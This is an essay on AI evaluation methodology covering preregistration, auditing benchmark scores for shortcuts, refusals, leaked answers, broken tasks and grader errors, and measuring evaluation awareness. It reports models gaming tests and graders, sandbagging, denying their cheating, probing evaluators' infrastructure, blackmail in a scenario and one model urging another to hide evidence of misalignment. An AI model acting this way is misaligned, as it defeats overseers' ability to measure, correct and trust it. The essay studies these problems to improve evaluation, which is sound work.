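*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much a finding can depend on choices that weren't fixed in advance. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it, in 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher who reported only one combination could have supported either conclusion. She considers ordinary benchmarks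 less exposed to this problem than behavioural experiments like hers, because their tasks and metrics are standard. But a hacking test with a custom harness and its own rules for refusals is closer to her experiments than to a multiple-choice exam.

Her template covers the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, and the limits on tokens and retries. It also includes the rules for excluding responses, the treatment of refusals, the main analysis and the decision rule. If another model grades the answers, the plan should also include that model's version and instructions. An evaluator of a new AI model should add a rule for shortcuts, such as finding a leftover answer file, because a model that takes one has neither solved the task nor failed it.

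The plan can include choices that depend on early results, as long as it gives the rule for making them. One of Vaccaro's examples is switching to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. An evaluator could also commit to doubling the token budget if scores on the tuning tasks are still rising.

When something unforeseen happens, the team may depart from the plan if it discloses and justifies the change. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a preregistered audit of academic AI evaluations, lists its deviations in a separate section. For example, if a team learns on the third day that a missing file makes one task impossible, it can drop the task, but its report should give the date, the reason, whether anyone had already seen the scores, and the result with and without that task.

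Vaccaro argues that preregistration matters for AI experiments even though anyone can rerun them in seconds, because easy reruns help researchers keep searching until something works, and published code doesn't reveal the versions a team tried first. A harder problem is that a team can search in private and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro would require teams to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried, but admits that dishonest researchers can lie.

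Completing the plan before the model is available offers better protection. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a protocol that was registered on 25 March 2026 and then applied to six models released after that date, so it could not have been fitted to them. The paper labels only the analysis of the first new model as confirmatory and the later ones as exploratory. An outside evaluator can get much the same protection by finishing its plan before the developer gives it access. In the International Network's description of preregistration, the team reviews and approves the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before it begins setting up the model.

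If publishing the plan might reveal hazardous tasks or an unannounced model, the evaluator can instead leave it with a third party or publish a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) hashed its protocol and kept the hash in the project's own repository. It had committed to reporting the failure if none of its candidate methods met a standard, and it reported that none met the strictest one. A hash kept only in the team's own files proves little about when the plan was written, so someone outside the team should receive it before the first run.

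The most serious objection is that a plan covers only what the team thought of beforehand. Many important discoveries about AI models came from people trying things out and noticing something odd, and a team that only follows its plan may miss the worst behaviour in the transcripts. Vaccaro replies that preregistration allows exploration and only requires researchers to label it. They can report surprising findings as exploratory, then check them with a second, preregistered test.

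Waiting for a second study to confirm an unplanned finding works for rates and comparisons, but it could be a mistake for a dangerous ability. If a tester happens to find a way to make a model write working attack code and can reproduce it, the model has the ability, even if the plan didn't cover it. But the tester noticed the method because it had worked, so a claim about how often it works still needs a test planned in advance.

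### What the official guidance covers

The best-known American guidance on these questions is NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmarks for language models and AI agents. It covers the process from defining the objective to reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

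The draft concentrates on capabilities. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton researchers, urged NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective, because average accuracy doesn't show whether a system performs consistently. The International Network's finished document builds on the NIST draft but deals with existing automated tests. It formally excludes agents, safeguards and behavioural tendencies, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents. A team testing an agent's hacking skills can use both documents but will have to settle much of its plan itself.

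### An invented plan

Suppose an outside team has to find out whether a new model is good enough at hacking to need extra safeguards. It has 164 multi-step security tasks and uses 4 for exploration, 40 for tuning and 120 for scoring. That is a smaller tuning share than the Network suggests, but the team needs a large evaluation set for a precise result. The team registers the following plan before the developer gives it access to the model.

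| Part of the plan | What the team fixes (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | Under strong elicitation, the model succeeds in at least 50% of attempts at multi-step security tasks of this kind |
| Decision | If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards before release |
| Tested system | The final checkpoint in a version with reduced refusals, with the harness chosen on the tuning tasks |
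| Attempts | Five at each of the 120 tasks, each from a fresh start, making 600 |
| Budget | Up to 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Main analysis | The share of the five attempts that succeed on each task, averaged over the 120 tasks |
| Decision rule | The threshold counts as reached unless the upper end of the 95% interval lies below 50% |

The full run could use 30 billion tokens. The team records when each success occurs, so it can also calculate the score at 25 million tokens per attempt and see whether the score is still rising.

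The team needs to spell out the main analysis because "solved" can mean several things when the model attempts each task five times. If the model succeeded exactly once on every task, its average success rate would be 20%. Counting tasks with at least one success would give 100%, and counting tasks with a majority of successes would give 0%. The team chooses the average because its claim is about how often an attempt succeeds.

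The plan also covers attempts that show neither success nor inability. If the test environment crashes, the team repeats the attempt. If the model takes a shortcut, the team closes the shortcut and tries again, and if the model refuses, the team changes the prompt using a method it wrote down in advance. Any attempt the team cannot repeat counts as a failure in the main analysis. The team then calculates a second score that counts those attempts as successes. If the two scores lead to different decisions, the team treats the threshold as reached.

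The 95% interval is a range around the score, calculated by a method that would capture the true success rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. Under the team's rule, a score of 45% with an interval from 38% to 52% would count as reaching the threshold, because a true rate of 50% is still within the interval. The interval accounts for chance but not for a token budget that was too small. If the score is still rising at 50 million tokens, a result below the threshold applies only to attackers who use no more than that.

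The rule in the plan gives the developer a reason to allow the evaluators more time, because a wide interval makes a safeguard requirement more likely. If safeguards were required only when the whole interval lay above 50%, the developer would gain by keeping the test short, since a small test has a wide interval and would seldom prove that a model had reached the threshold. The plan's rule also causes more false alarms. For example, a model with a true success rate of 47% would often get safeguards that a perfectly precise test would not have required.

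## Auditing the score: shortcuts, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and faulty grading

The plan for the invented hacking test specifies how the team will treat attempts in which the model refuses or takes a shortcut. The scoring program can't apply those rules because it checks only whether the model submitted the right flag. Suppose it counts 342 successes in 600 attempts, a headline score of 57.0% (all figures in this example are invented). To follow its plan, the team has to find out which of the 342 successes and 258 failures are genuine. It does this through a validity audit, a systematic check of the tasks, scoring and transcripts for faults that distort the score.

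Better tasks reduce the need for an audit but don't remove it. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that designers can't foresee every loophole and that more capable models will probably find more of them. They also point out that analysing the transcripts costs far less than running more tests.

### How to carry out the audit

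1. Inspect the tasks. A specialist reads the instructions, the reference solution and the grading code, looking for missing information and leftover answers.
2. Run small trials. The grader should pass the reference solution and fail an empty answer, and a few attempts by a model will show whether the tools work.
3. Read transcripts of successes as well as failures.
4. Scan the remaining transcripts with an automated tool.
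5. Check the tool's verdicts against human labels.
6. Classify each confirmed fault by its cause.
7. Rescore the results under the rules in the plan.
8. Report the original and corrected scores, with the number of attempts each correction affected.

The inspection and the trials come before the main run, when the team can still repair a task without repeating hundreds of attempts.

Nobody can read 600 long transcripts in full, so the team has to choose what to read. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the UK institute, CAISI and METR, suggest in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* looking where something seems odd. A success after very few steps may be the result of a shortcut. If a model solves hard tasks but fails easy ones, an easy task may be broken. Attempts that ended at the token limit or after repeated tool errors may be poor evidence of the model's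 ability. Reading only the start and end of some transcripts lets the team cover more of them.

Dubois and colleagues show why this reading has to come before automated scanning. They ran each of Cybench's 40 hacking challenges ten times, and the score was unexpectedly low. In the low-scoring transcripts, a model declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched for words such as "sorry" and "not able", which found a few refusals but missed others because models word their refusals differently. Anyone relying on the keyword search alone would have concluded that refusals were rare.

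Evaluators therefore use language models to scan transcripts. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a scanner built from three reviewer models. Each reviewer gets the transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and a rubric with examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. It returns the type of cheating, a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averages the three confidence scores and reports cases where the result is at least 5.

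CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests making the scanner too sensitive at first. For example, the reviewers might flag every internet search, and people then discard the harmless ones. CAISI found that reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solution, and that their disagreements exposed unclear rules in the rubric. It also stores the human labels to test later versions of the scanner.

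If the team checks only the flagged transcripts, it can count false alarms but not the cases the scanner missed. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts and reviewers confirm 80 of them. The reviewers then read a random 90 of the 900 unflagged transcripts and find two more cases, which suggests about 20 in all 900. The scanner has therefore caught roughly 80 of 100 cases (these figures are also invented). Testing the scanner on a set of known cases is less demanding, because the set contains only the kinds of cheating that somebody has already recognised.

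Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In hacking tests by the UK's AISI, models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, July 2026). Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, so a scanner has to examine a model's actions as well as its reasoning.

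### What each fault does to the score

| Fault | Usual effect on a capability score | How to detect it | Defensible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Too high | Compare each success with the intended solution | Close the shortcut and repeat the attempt, or count it as a failure |
| Refusal | Too low | Read failures for steps the model declined or abandoned | Repeat with a version that refuses less, or report refusals separately |
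| Leaked answer | Too high | Look for lookups in transcripts and test what the model remembers | Block the source and repeat, or use new tasks |
| Broken task | Too low or too high | Have specialists review the task and its tests | Repair and repeat, or drop the task for every model |
| Grader error | Too low or too high | Have people regrade a random sample | Fix the grader and regrade every attempt |
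| Degraded service | Too low | Check error logs and repeat control tasks | Repeat every attempt from the affected period |

### Shortcuts

CAISI searched its own old transcripts for cheating. In the resulting December 2025 report, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. A model can cheat in this sense without breaking a stated rule or meaning to deceive anyone. The report's *Background* section explains that the evaluator's intent is what matters for the measurement. If a model reaches the flag in a way the rules allow but the evaluators didn't intend, its score is not evidence of the skill being tested.

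Hamin and Edelman distinguish two kinds of cheating: solution contamination, in which the model obtains the answer, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. In at least 0.3% of Cybench transcripts, the model succeeded by finding the answer online. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for models to fix, the two kinds of cheating together accounted for about 0.3%. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where models attack software with known vulnerabilities, the share was 4.8%, because models could produce the required effect on the target without using the intended vulnerability.

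These shares are small, but they are minimums and come from a mixture of older models. They also average over tasks with very different weaknesses. CAISI found that several models had exploited the same few CVE-Bench tasks, so closing those loopholes would remove much of the problem. Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes.

All five models AISI tested tried to cheat in some of its hacking tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This rate counts attempts, so it can't be compared with CAISI's, which counts only successful solutions. AISI reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them.

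In one of AISI's cases, the team had misconfigured a test so that no model could solve it. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert but did no damage. An unsolvable task may therefore lead to a security incident as well as a wrongly recorded failure, which is another reason to try out tasks before the main run.

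Shortcuts can change a result far more than CAISI's percentages suggest. They led METR to revise GPT-5.4's time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The cheating included extracting information about hidden tests and expected answers. METR calculated the model's time horizon at 50% reliability in three ways.

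| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the shortcut attempts as failures assumes that the model would never have solved those tasks without the shortcut, and counting them as successes assumes that it always would have. Discarding them assumes that the remaining attempts are a fair guide to the missing ones. Here, discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval.

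The choice also changes the model's rank. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Instead, it concluded from OpenAI-supplied benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. That conclusion is plausible, but it relies more on the developer's own results than an outside test normally should.

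Closing the shortcut and rerunning the task, as the invented plan requires, avoids these assumptions. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (ddkang) reports that agents' success rates fell by up to 10% after the benchmark's developers closed one loophole, which affected three tasks. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In hacking tests, it lets models install software and visit only approved sites, rather than cutting off all access, because models also use the internet legitimately, for instance to read documentation.

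Vague instructions can penalise the model that obeys them most carefully, since the others gain from ignoring them. CAISI once forbade models to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although human researchers would often download the software's source code. Its revised rules allow the download but forbid looking up an analysis of the flaw. Instructions can also change how often a model cheats, so a team measuring this needs to report the exact wording.

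### Refusals

A refusal is easy to spot when the model declines outright. Kirgis and colleagues call this a hard refusal, and call it a soft refusal when the model stops engaging without explanation.

If the team can't repeat a refused attempt in the way its plan requires, it can leave refusals out of the score and report how many there were. But this assumes the model would have done as well on the refused attempts as on the rest. That often looks doubtful, because a model is likely to refuse the most openly harmful tasks, and these may also be unusually hard or easy.

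Soft refusals are hard to tell from real failures. A model that gives up halfway may be unable to continue, or it may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), which requires separate tests. Where reviewers can't tell, the team should label the case "unclear" and show how the score changes if it counts all such cases as refusals.

### Leaked answers

Answers can leak to a model during training or during the test. Leaks during the test usually leave a trace, such as a visit to a page with the solution. According to CAISI, Scale AI, which also tests models, found that performance fell by about 15% when access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored, was blocked.

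The test environment can leak answers even without internet access. A copy of a software project may include its later history, which contains a human programmer's fix for the fault the model is asked to repair. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from such histories, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group prevents this by blocking network access and removing all history after the date of the original fault report. It also keeps a dated list of changes to its setup, so readers can see when a correction might have affected scores.

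Exposure in training is harder to detect, because the transcript may contain only a quick, correct answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for it. GPT-5 received the details of a task, including the original human fix, and had 15 turns to get another model to reproduce them from memory. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in its questions.

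OpenAI probed three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that for some tasks each could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description. This is good evidence that the models had seen those tasks in training. A model's failure to recall a task is weaker evidence that it had not seen it, because another prompt might have worked. Recall also doesn't show how much the exposure raised the score, since the model might have solved the task anyway. The evaluator therefore needs to use new tasks or limit its claim, because it doesn't know how many points to subtract.

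Private test sets reduce the risk by keeping questions or answers unpublished. In a blind test, the developer sees none of the data beforehand. NIST set up a blind testing programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the programme tests models on blind data in an environment that NIST keeps separate, and uses the same metrics and scoring for all of them. Participation is voluntary. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that the first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme therefore does not yet test for dangerous capabilities such as hacking.

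Keeping test tasks private has drawbacks. Outside specialists can't report a broken task they have never seen. And if the evaluator tests a model through the developer's servers, the developer receives the questions, so the contract has to prohibit it from keeping them or training on them. Privacy also doesn't stop models from gaming the grader. The benchmark with the most successful cheating in CAISI's study was its internal CVE-Bench, which includes private tasks.

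### Broken tasks

Even benchmarks that experts have checked can contain many broken tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix a real software bug and pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of those 500, which its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

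OpenAI found that 59.4% of the 138 problems had material faults. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation detail. One test, for example, looked for a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. The 138 were all problems that o3 often failed, and this audit didn't cover the other 362 in the benchmark. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the full benchmark.

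Leaked answers can hide such faults. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included information about a later version of the software, including a detail that the tests required but the description left out. The model passed, so its result didn't reveal that the task was unfair to models without that information.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the method. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Investigator agents, which could run the tests, then inspected each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers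 reviewed each task and formed an opinion before looking at the automated analysis.

The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. The two groups agreed on the type of fault in 74% of the cases that the agent review had flagged. They differed most on tests that were too lenient, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, against 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Because both reviews started from the filter's list, they would have missed any faults in the other 445 tasks.

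Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The best result on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task would score only about 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 10 percentage points. It may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the answer. Dropping the broken tasks would therefore remove some successes as well as failures, and the score could rise or fall.

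A defensible way to correct for a broken task is to remove every model's attempts at it, whatever their result. Repairing the task and running it again is better, because the test then keeps its original range. If the tasks that break most often are also the longest, dropping them makes the test easier, and the team should report that.

### Grader errors

Sometimes the task is sound but the grading is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in METR's software tasks that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On another benchmark, CORE-Bench, the grader accepted too narrow a range of answers, which understated another model's performance by 17%. Errors of this size can make a new model look no better than an old one.

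Using another language model as the grader adds risk, because it may give the same answer different grades on different occasions. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Reviewers should not see the automated grade first, because it may influence theirs. The sample should include both passes and failures, because reviewing only failures can show that the grader was too strict but not that it was too lenient.

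According to VentureBeat, Datacurve reviewed trials from SWE-bench Pro and found that the graders had given the wrong verdict in about a third of them. Datacurve makes a rival coding benchmark, so it benefits if developers lose confidence in SWE-bench Pro. But OpenAI's audit, which counted faulty tasks rather than wrong verdicts, also found serious problems with the tests.

After fixing the grader, the team should regrade every stored answer from every model. Correcting only the disputed answers would favour the model whose developer complained most. When regrading everything by hand would take too long, the team can estimate the grader's error rate from the sample and allow for it in the statistics.

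Even a grader that works correctly can produce a misleading score if the task's simulated environment is faulty. In τ-Bench Airline, one model acts as a customer-service agent and another plays the customer. Kirgis and colleagues examined a measure that credits a task only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts, which means one bad exchange with the simulated customer is enough to lose the credit. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered leading agents' results on this measure by nearly 50%.

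### A model that runs badly

Checking the tasks and the grader may not reveal a fault in the service that supplies the model. An overloaded server may cut answers short, or a wrong setting may limit how long the model can reason. The developer may also supply a compressed version that is cheaper to run. In each case, the score is for a weaker system than the one customers will use.

The team can watch for this by recording errors, response times and answer lengths, and by repeating a few control tasks at the start, middle and end of the run. A sudden drop on these tasks is a reason to stop and ask the developer why. Before the main run, the team can also try to reproduce a known result. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how its setup reproduced the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 using OpenAI's own harness. An unreleased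 model has no published score, but the developer can share its own results on a few agreed tasks.

A match shows only that the setup worked on that day, so the control tasks are still necessary. If they reveal a period when the setup was faulty, the team should repeat every attempt from that period. Repeating only the failed attempts would give the model extra chances to succeed and make its score too high.

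### Rescoring the invented example

The audit of the 600 hacking attempts finds three faults. The model took a shortcut in 36 of the 342 recorded successes. Six of the 120 tasks are unsolvable, and all 30 attempts at them failed. The model refused in another 24 failures. The team can't repeat any of these attempts because its access to the model has ended.

| Question (all figures invented) | Calculation | Score |
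|---|---:|---:|
| How often did the scoring program record a success? | 342 of 600 | 57.0% |
| In what share of all planned attempts did the model solve the task properly? | 306 of 600 | 51.0% |
| How often did it do so on solvable tasks, with refusals counted as failures? | 306 of 570 | 53.7% |
| How often did it do so on solvable tasks when it didn't refuse? | 306 of 546 | 56.0% |

Under the plan, 51.0% is the main result, because any attempt that the team can't repeat counts as a failure. The 53.7% figure better describes what this version of the model does with working tasks, since nobody could have solved the other six. The plan didn't mention unsolvable tasks, so the team reports this figure as an addition. Of the four figures, 56.0% comes closest to measuring ability, but it depends on the assumption that the refused attempts resemble the others.

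It also counts the 36 shortcuts as failed attempts. If the team excludes them too, on the grounds that they do not show whether the model could have solved the tasks properly, the result is 306 of 510, or 60.0%. An evaluator who excludes refusals but counts shortcuts as failures has to explain the difference. One possible reason is that the model had the chance to solve the task properly and took a shortcut instead, but that describes its behaviour more than its ability.

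The audited score of 56.0% is close to the headline score of 57.0% because two corrections nearly cancelled out. The audit removed 36 false successes and 54 failures that didn't reflect ability. The same scoring program could be far off on a model that takes more shortcuts and refuses less often.

The plan also requires a second score that counts the 90 unrepeatable attempts as successes, which gives 396 of 600, or 66.0%. Both 51.0% and 66.0% are above the 50% threshold, so the developer has to add safeguards either way. If the threshold had been 55%, the original score and the one without refusals would have been above it, while 51.0% and 53.7% would have been below. The team would then have had to apply its rule for conflicting scores and treat the threshold as reached.

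### Whether rescoring lets evaluators choose the result

A developer that dislikes the result may object, with some justification, that the team has produced several scores from one test and can pick the one it prefers. Each correction in the example is reasonable, but together they move the score by several points. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of more than 20, although they all come from the same attempts.

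Keeping the uncorrected score would not solve the problem, because it also means choosing to count shortcuts as successes and refusals as failures. Few people would defend that choice if they had to state it openly. Rules fixed before the test, such as those in the team's plan or METR's standing rule on cheating, offer better protection.

Reviewers must still judge which attempts such rules cover. Two reviewers may disagree about whether reading a program's source code was a shortcut or ordinary research. The team can limit this discretion by having reviewers classify each attempt independently, without knowing which model produced it or how close the total score is to the threshold. The team should record disagreements and, where they matter, report the score under both readings.

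The audit must also search as hard for false successes as for false failures. OpenAI's review of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems started from tasks that its own model often failed, so it was well suited to finding reasons why scores were too low. Such an audit would tend to inflate the model's score if nobody examined the successes. OpenAI did test separately for leaked answers, which had raised scores, and it abandoned the benchmark instead of publishing a higher score for o3.

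In its guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement. A reader who rejects a correction can then undo it. In the example, someone who thinks 10 of the 36 shortcuts were legitimate can add them back and get 316 of 600, or 52.7%. If the report gives only the final 51.0%, the reader can't make that calculation or tell whether the evaluator's choices decided the outcome.

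## Measuring whether a model reacts to being tested

The audit of the invented hacking test corrected the score for shortcuts, refusals and unsolvable tasks, and treated the remaining transcripts as a fair sample of the model's behavior. But a test often contains clues that it is a test, such as an oddly convenient email or a file called "grader". If those clues change the model's output, even accurate transcripts can mislead anyone who uses them to predict what the model will do in real use.

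How much this matters depends on the result. The example's main score of 51.0% (an invented figure) already triggers safeguards, and if the model was sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), its true ability would be even higher. If the score had been 25%, the developer could have released the model without extra safeguards, so the team would need to know whether the model had been sandbagging. In a test of behaviour, such as whether a model lies to its user, the same doubt applies to any good result.

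### Demand characteristics

Psychologists have long had this problem with people. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Martin Orne (1962) argued that people in an experiment try to work out its purpose and then behave as a "good subject" would, which often means confirming the hypothesis. He used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey the hypothesis, taken together. These include the laboratory, the experimenter's manner, the procedure itself and rumours about the study. For instance, any student given the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the researchers expect a change.

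Orne tested whether such cues alone could produce a result. Other researchers had reported striking effects of sensory deprivation, and he suspected that the release forms and red "panic button" in those studies were partly responsible. His team left people for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group signed the forms and saw the button. His team told the other group that they were only controls and gave them no button. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, but only six of the differences were significant, at a lenient 10% level.

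Psychologists later distinguished four roles that subjects take. A cooperative subject tries to confirm the hypothesis, and a faithful one follows the instructions exactly. An apprehensive subject worries about being judged and gives respectable answers. A contrary subject works out the hypothesis in order to spoil the study. The same cue can therefore push results in different directions. Orne suspected that cues influence subjects most when they suggest the purpose without making it obvious, because people who see exactly what the experimenter wants may do the opposite in an effort to be honest.

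Orne recommended asking subjects after the experiment what they thought it was for. The questioner should begin with an open question, become specific only later, and not know how the subject behaved. Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance", in which neither side presses the matter because a subject who admits to having seen through the experiment spoils his own contribution and the experimenter loses data. An evaluator who has spent weeks building a scenario has a similar reason not to look hard for signs that the model recognised it as a test.

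### What carries over to language models

A model's output depends on all the text it receives, so a cue can change the output even if the model isn't trying to please anyone. For example, training may have made cautious answers more likely after text that resembles a safety test. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a high score, can also strengthen reasoning about what the grader rewards. Apollo Research reported in July 2026 that reinforcement learning, as developers use it for their products, increases "reward-seeking", in which a model does whatever it predicts its grader will reward.

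The four roles are therefore useful for describing a model's output, but not for explaining it. A model that becomes unusually proper during a test resembles the apprehensive subject, and one that sandbags resembles the contrary subject, but neither resemblance is evidence of anxiety or spite. The term "evaluation awareness" needs the same caution, because the measurements described below detect signs that a model distinguishes a test from real use but don't settle whether it experiences anything.

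Human volunteers know that they are in an experiment, but evaluators usually don't tell a model that it is being tested, so whether it recognizes the test can vary from one run to the next. Evaluators can also restart a model from the same point a thousand times with one sentence changed, an advantage Orne lacked because a person can be new to an experiment only once. But a model's training text may include descriptions of the test it is taking. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo, described an experimental OpenAI model that often claimed to remember tasks and attributed some to Redwood Research.

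### Contrived scenarios and the opposite error

The main concern about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave better in a test than in use. But a test can also make a model look worse than it is, by putting it in a situation that invites misbehaviour and would rarely occur elsewhere. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, makes the fullest case for taking this second error seriously.

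"Lessons from a Chimp: AI 'Scheming' and the Quest for Ape Language" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and some researchers took such moments as evidence of language. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Much of Nim's signing looked like repeated requests that went on until food arrived.

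Summerfield and colleagues see similar prompting in some AI studies. In one well-known story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In another study, a model blackmailed an employee after learning of his affair from an email. The researchers had written the scenario to put strong pressure on the model and close off other ways to reach its goal. The study showed that the model could produce blackmail, but gave little idea of how often it would do so in an ordinary office.

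They propose testing the mundane explanation as well. Suppose researchers tell a model to pursue a goal "at all costs" and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working, which may look like resistance to human control. The researchers could then tell a model to recommend one dessert, and also tell it that another is better. If it wavers in the same way, conflicting instructions explain the first result just as well as a drive for survival does. Apollo Research's own report, *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, gives this view some support. It found that the goals in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a task) significantly influenced how deceptively GPT-5 behaved.

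Summerfield and colleagues accept some findings, such as that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat at chess by rewriting the board in 74% of its games against a strong chess program. They also answer several objections they expect from other researchers. One is that a single alarming case is enough when the worst outcome is a catastrophe. They reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may have cheated or made a mistake, and we can only know which from a pattern. Another is that a model able to scheme is dangerous whether or not it tends to. They reply that such a model is less of a risk if it is fully compliant, because people can tell it what to do.

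That last reply is weaker than the first. A criminal can also tell a compliant model what to do, and an honest business may write "nothing else matters" into its instructions without thinking about the consequences. An extreme scenario is a reasonable way to test how a model responds to such an instruction, provided the report doesn't present the result as how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use.

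Events since 2025 have also made such behaviour harder to attribute to fiction alone. METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol mentions incidents, reported by OpenAI, in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. To learn how common this is, an evaluator still needs the counts and comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues ask for.

### Four ways to look for awareness

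| Measure | What the team does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated awareness | Counts runs in which the written reasoning mentions a test | Recognition that the model doesn't write down |
| Inquiry after the run | Asks the model what the task was for | Whether the idea was there before the question |
| Sorting transcripts | Asks the model to tell test transcripts from real ones | Whether the model makes that distinction during its own work |
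| Probes on activations | Looks for signs of test recognition in the model's internal numbers | Whether those signs affect behaviour |

If the developer shares the model's reasoning, the easiest method is to count how often the model says there that it may be being tested. The team first has to decide which statements count, since a passing remark that something "could be a test" is weaker evidence than a paragraph about what the graders want. The rate will change with that threshold, and it may also rise just because a model writes longer reasoning.

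A model sometimes says it suspects a test because of its own false beliefs, not because of a flaw in the test. Hobbhahn recalled a scenario in which a model from OpenAI's o4-mini series learned about its own successor. The model insisted that the next system had to be GPT-5 and would not accept that anything called o4 existed, so Apollo had to rewrite the scenario. Models are often confused about the date too. Such false beliefs can make a genuine request look fake, so models may also suspect a test in real use.

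After a run, an evaluator can ask the model whether it thought it was being tested, as Orne asked human subjects what they thought an experiment was for. Asking in a copy of the finished conversation keeps the question from affecting the run. But "Was this a test?" can still affect the answer, because it suggests the idea to the model. A model's account of its own conduct may also be wrong, as the UK institute found when it asked models whether they had cheated. Orne warned that subjects may infer the purpose from what they have just done. He suggested explaining the procedure to people who had not taken part and asking them what they thought it was for. An evaluator can similarly show only the task to fresh copies of the model and ask what they think it is for.

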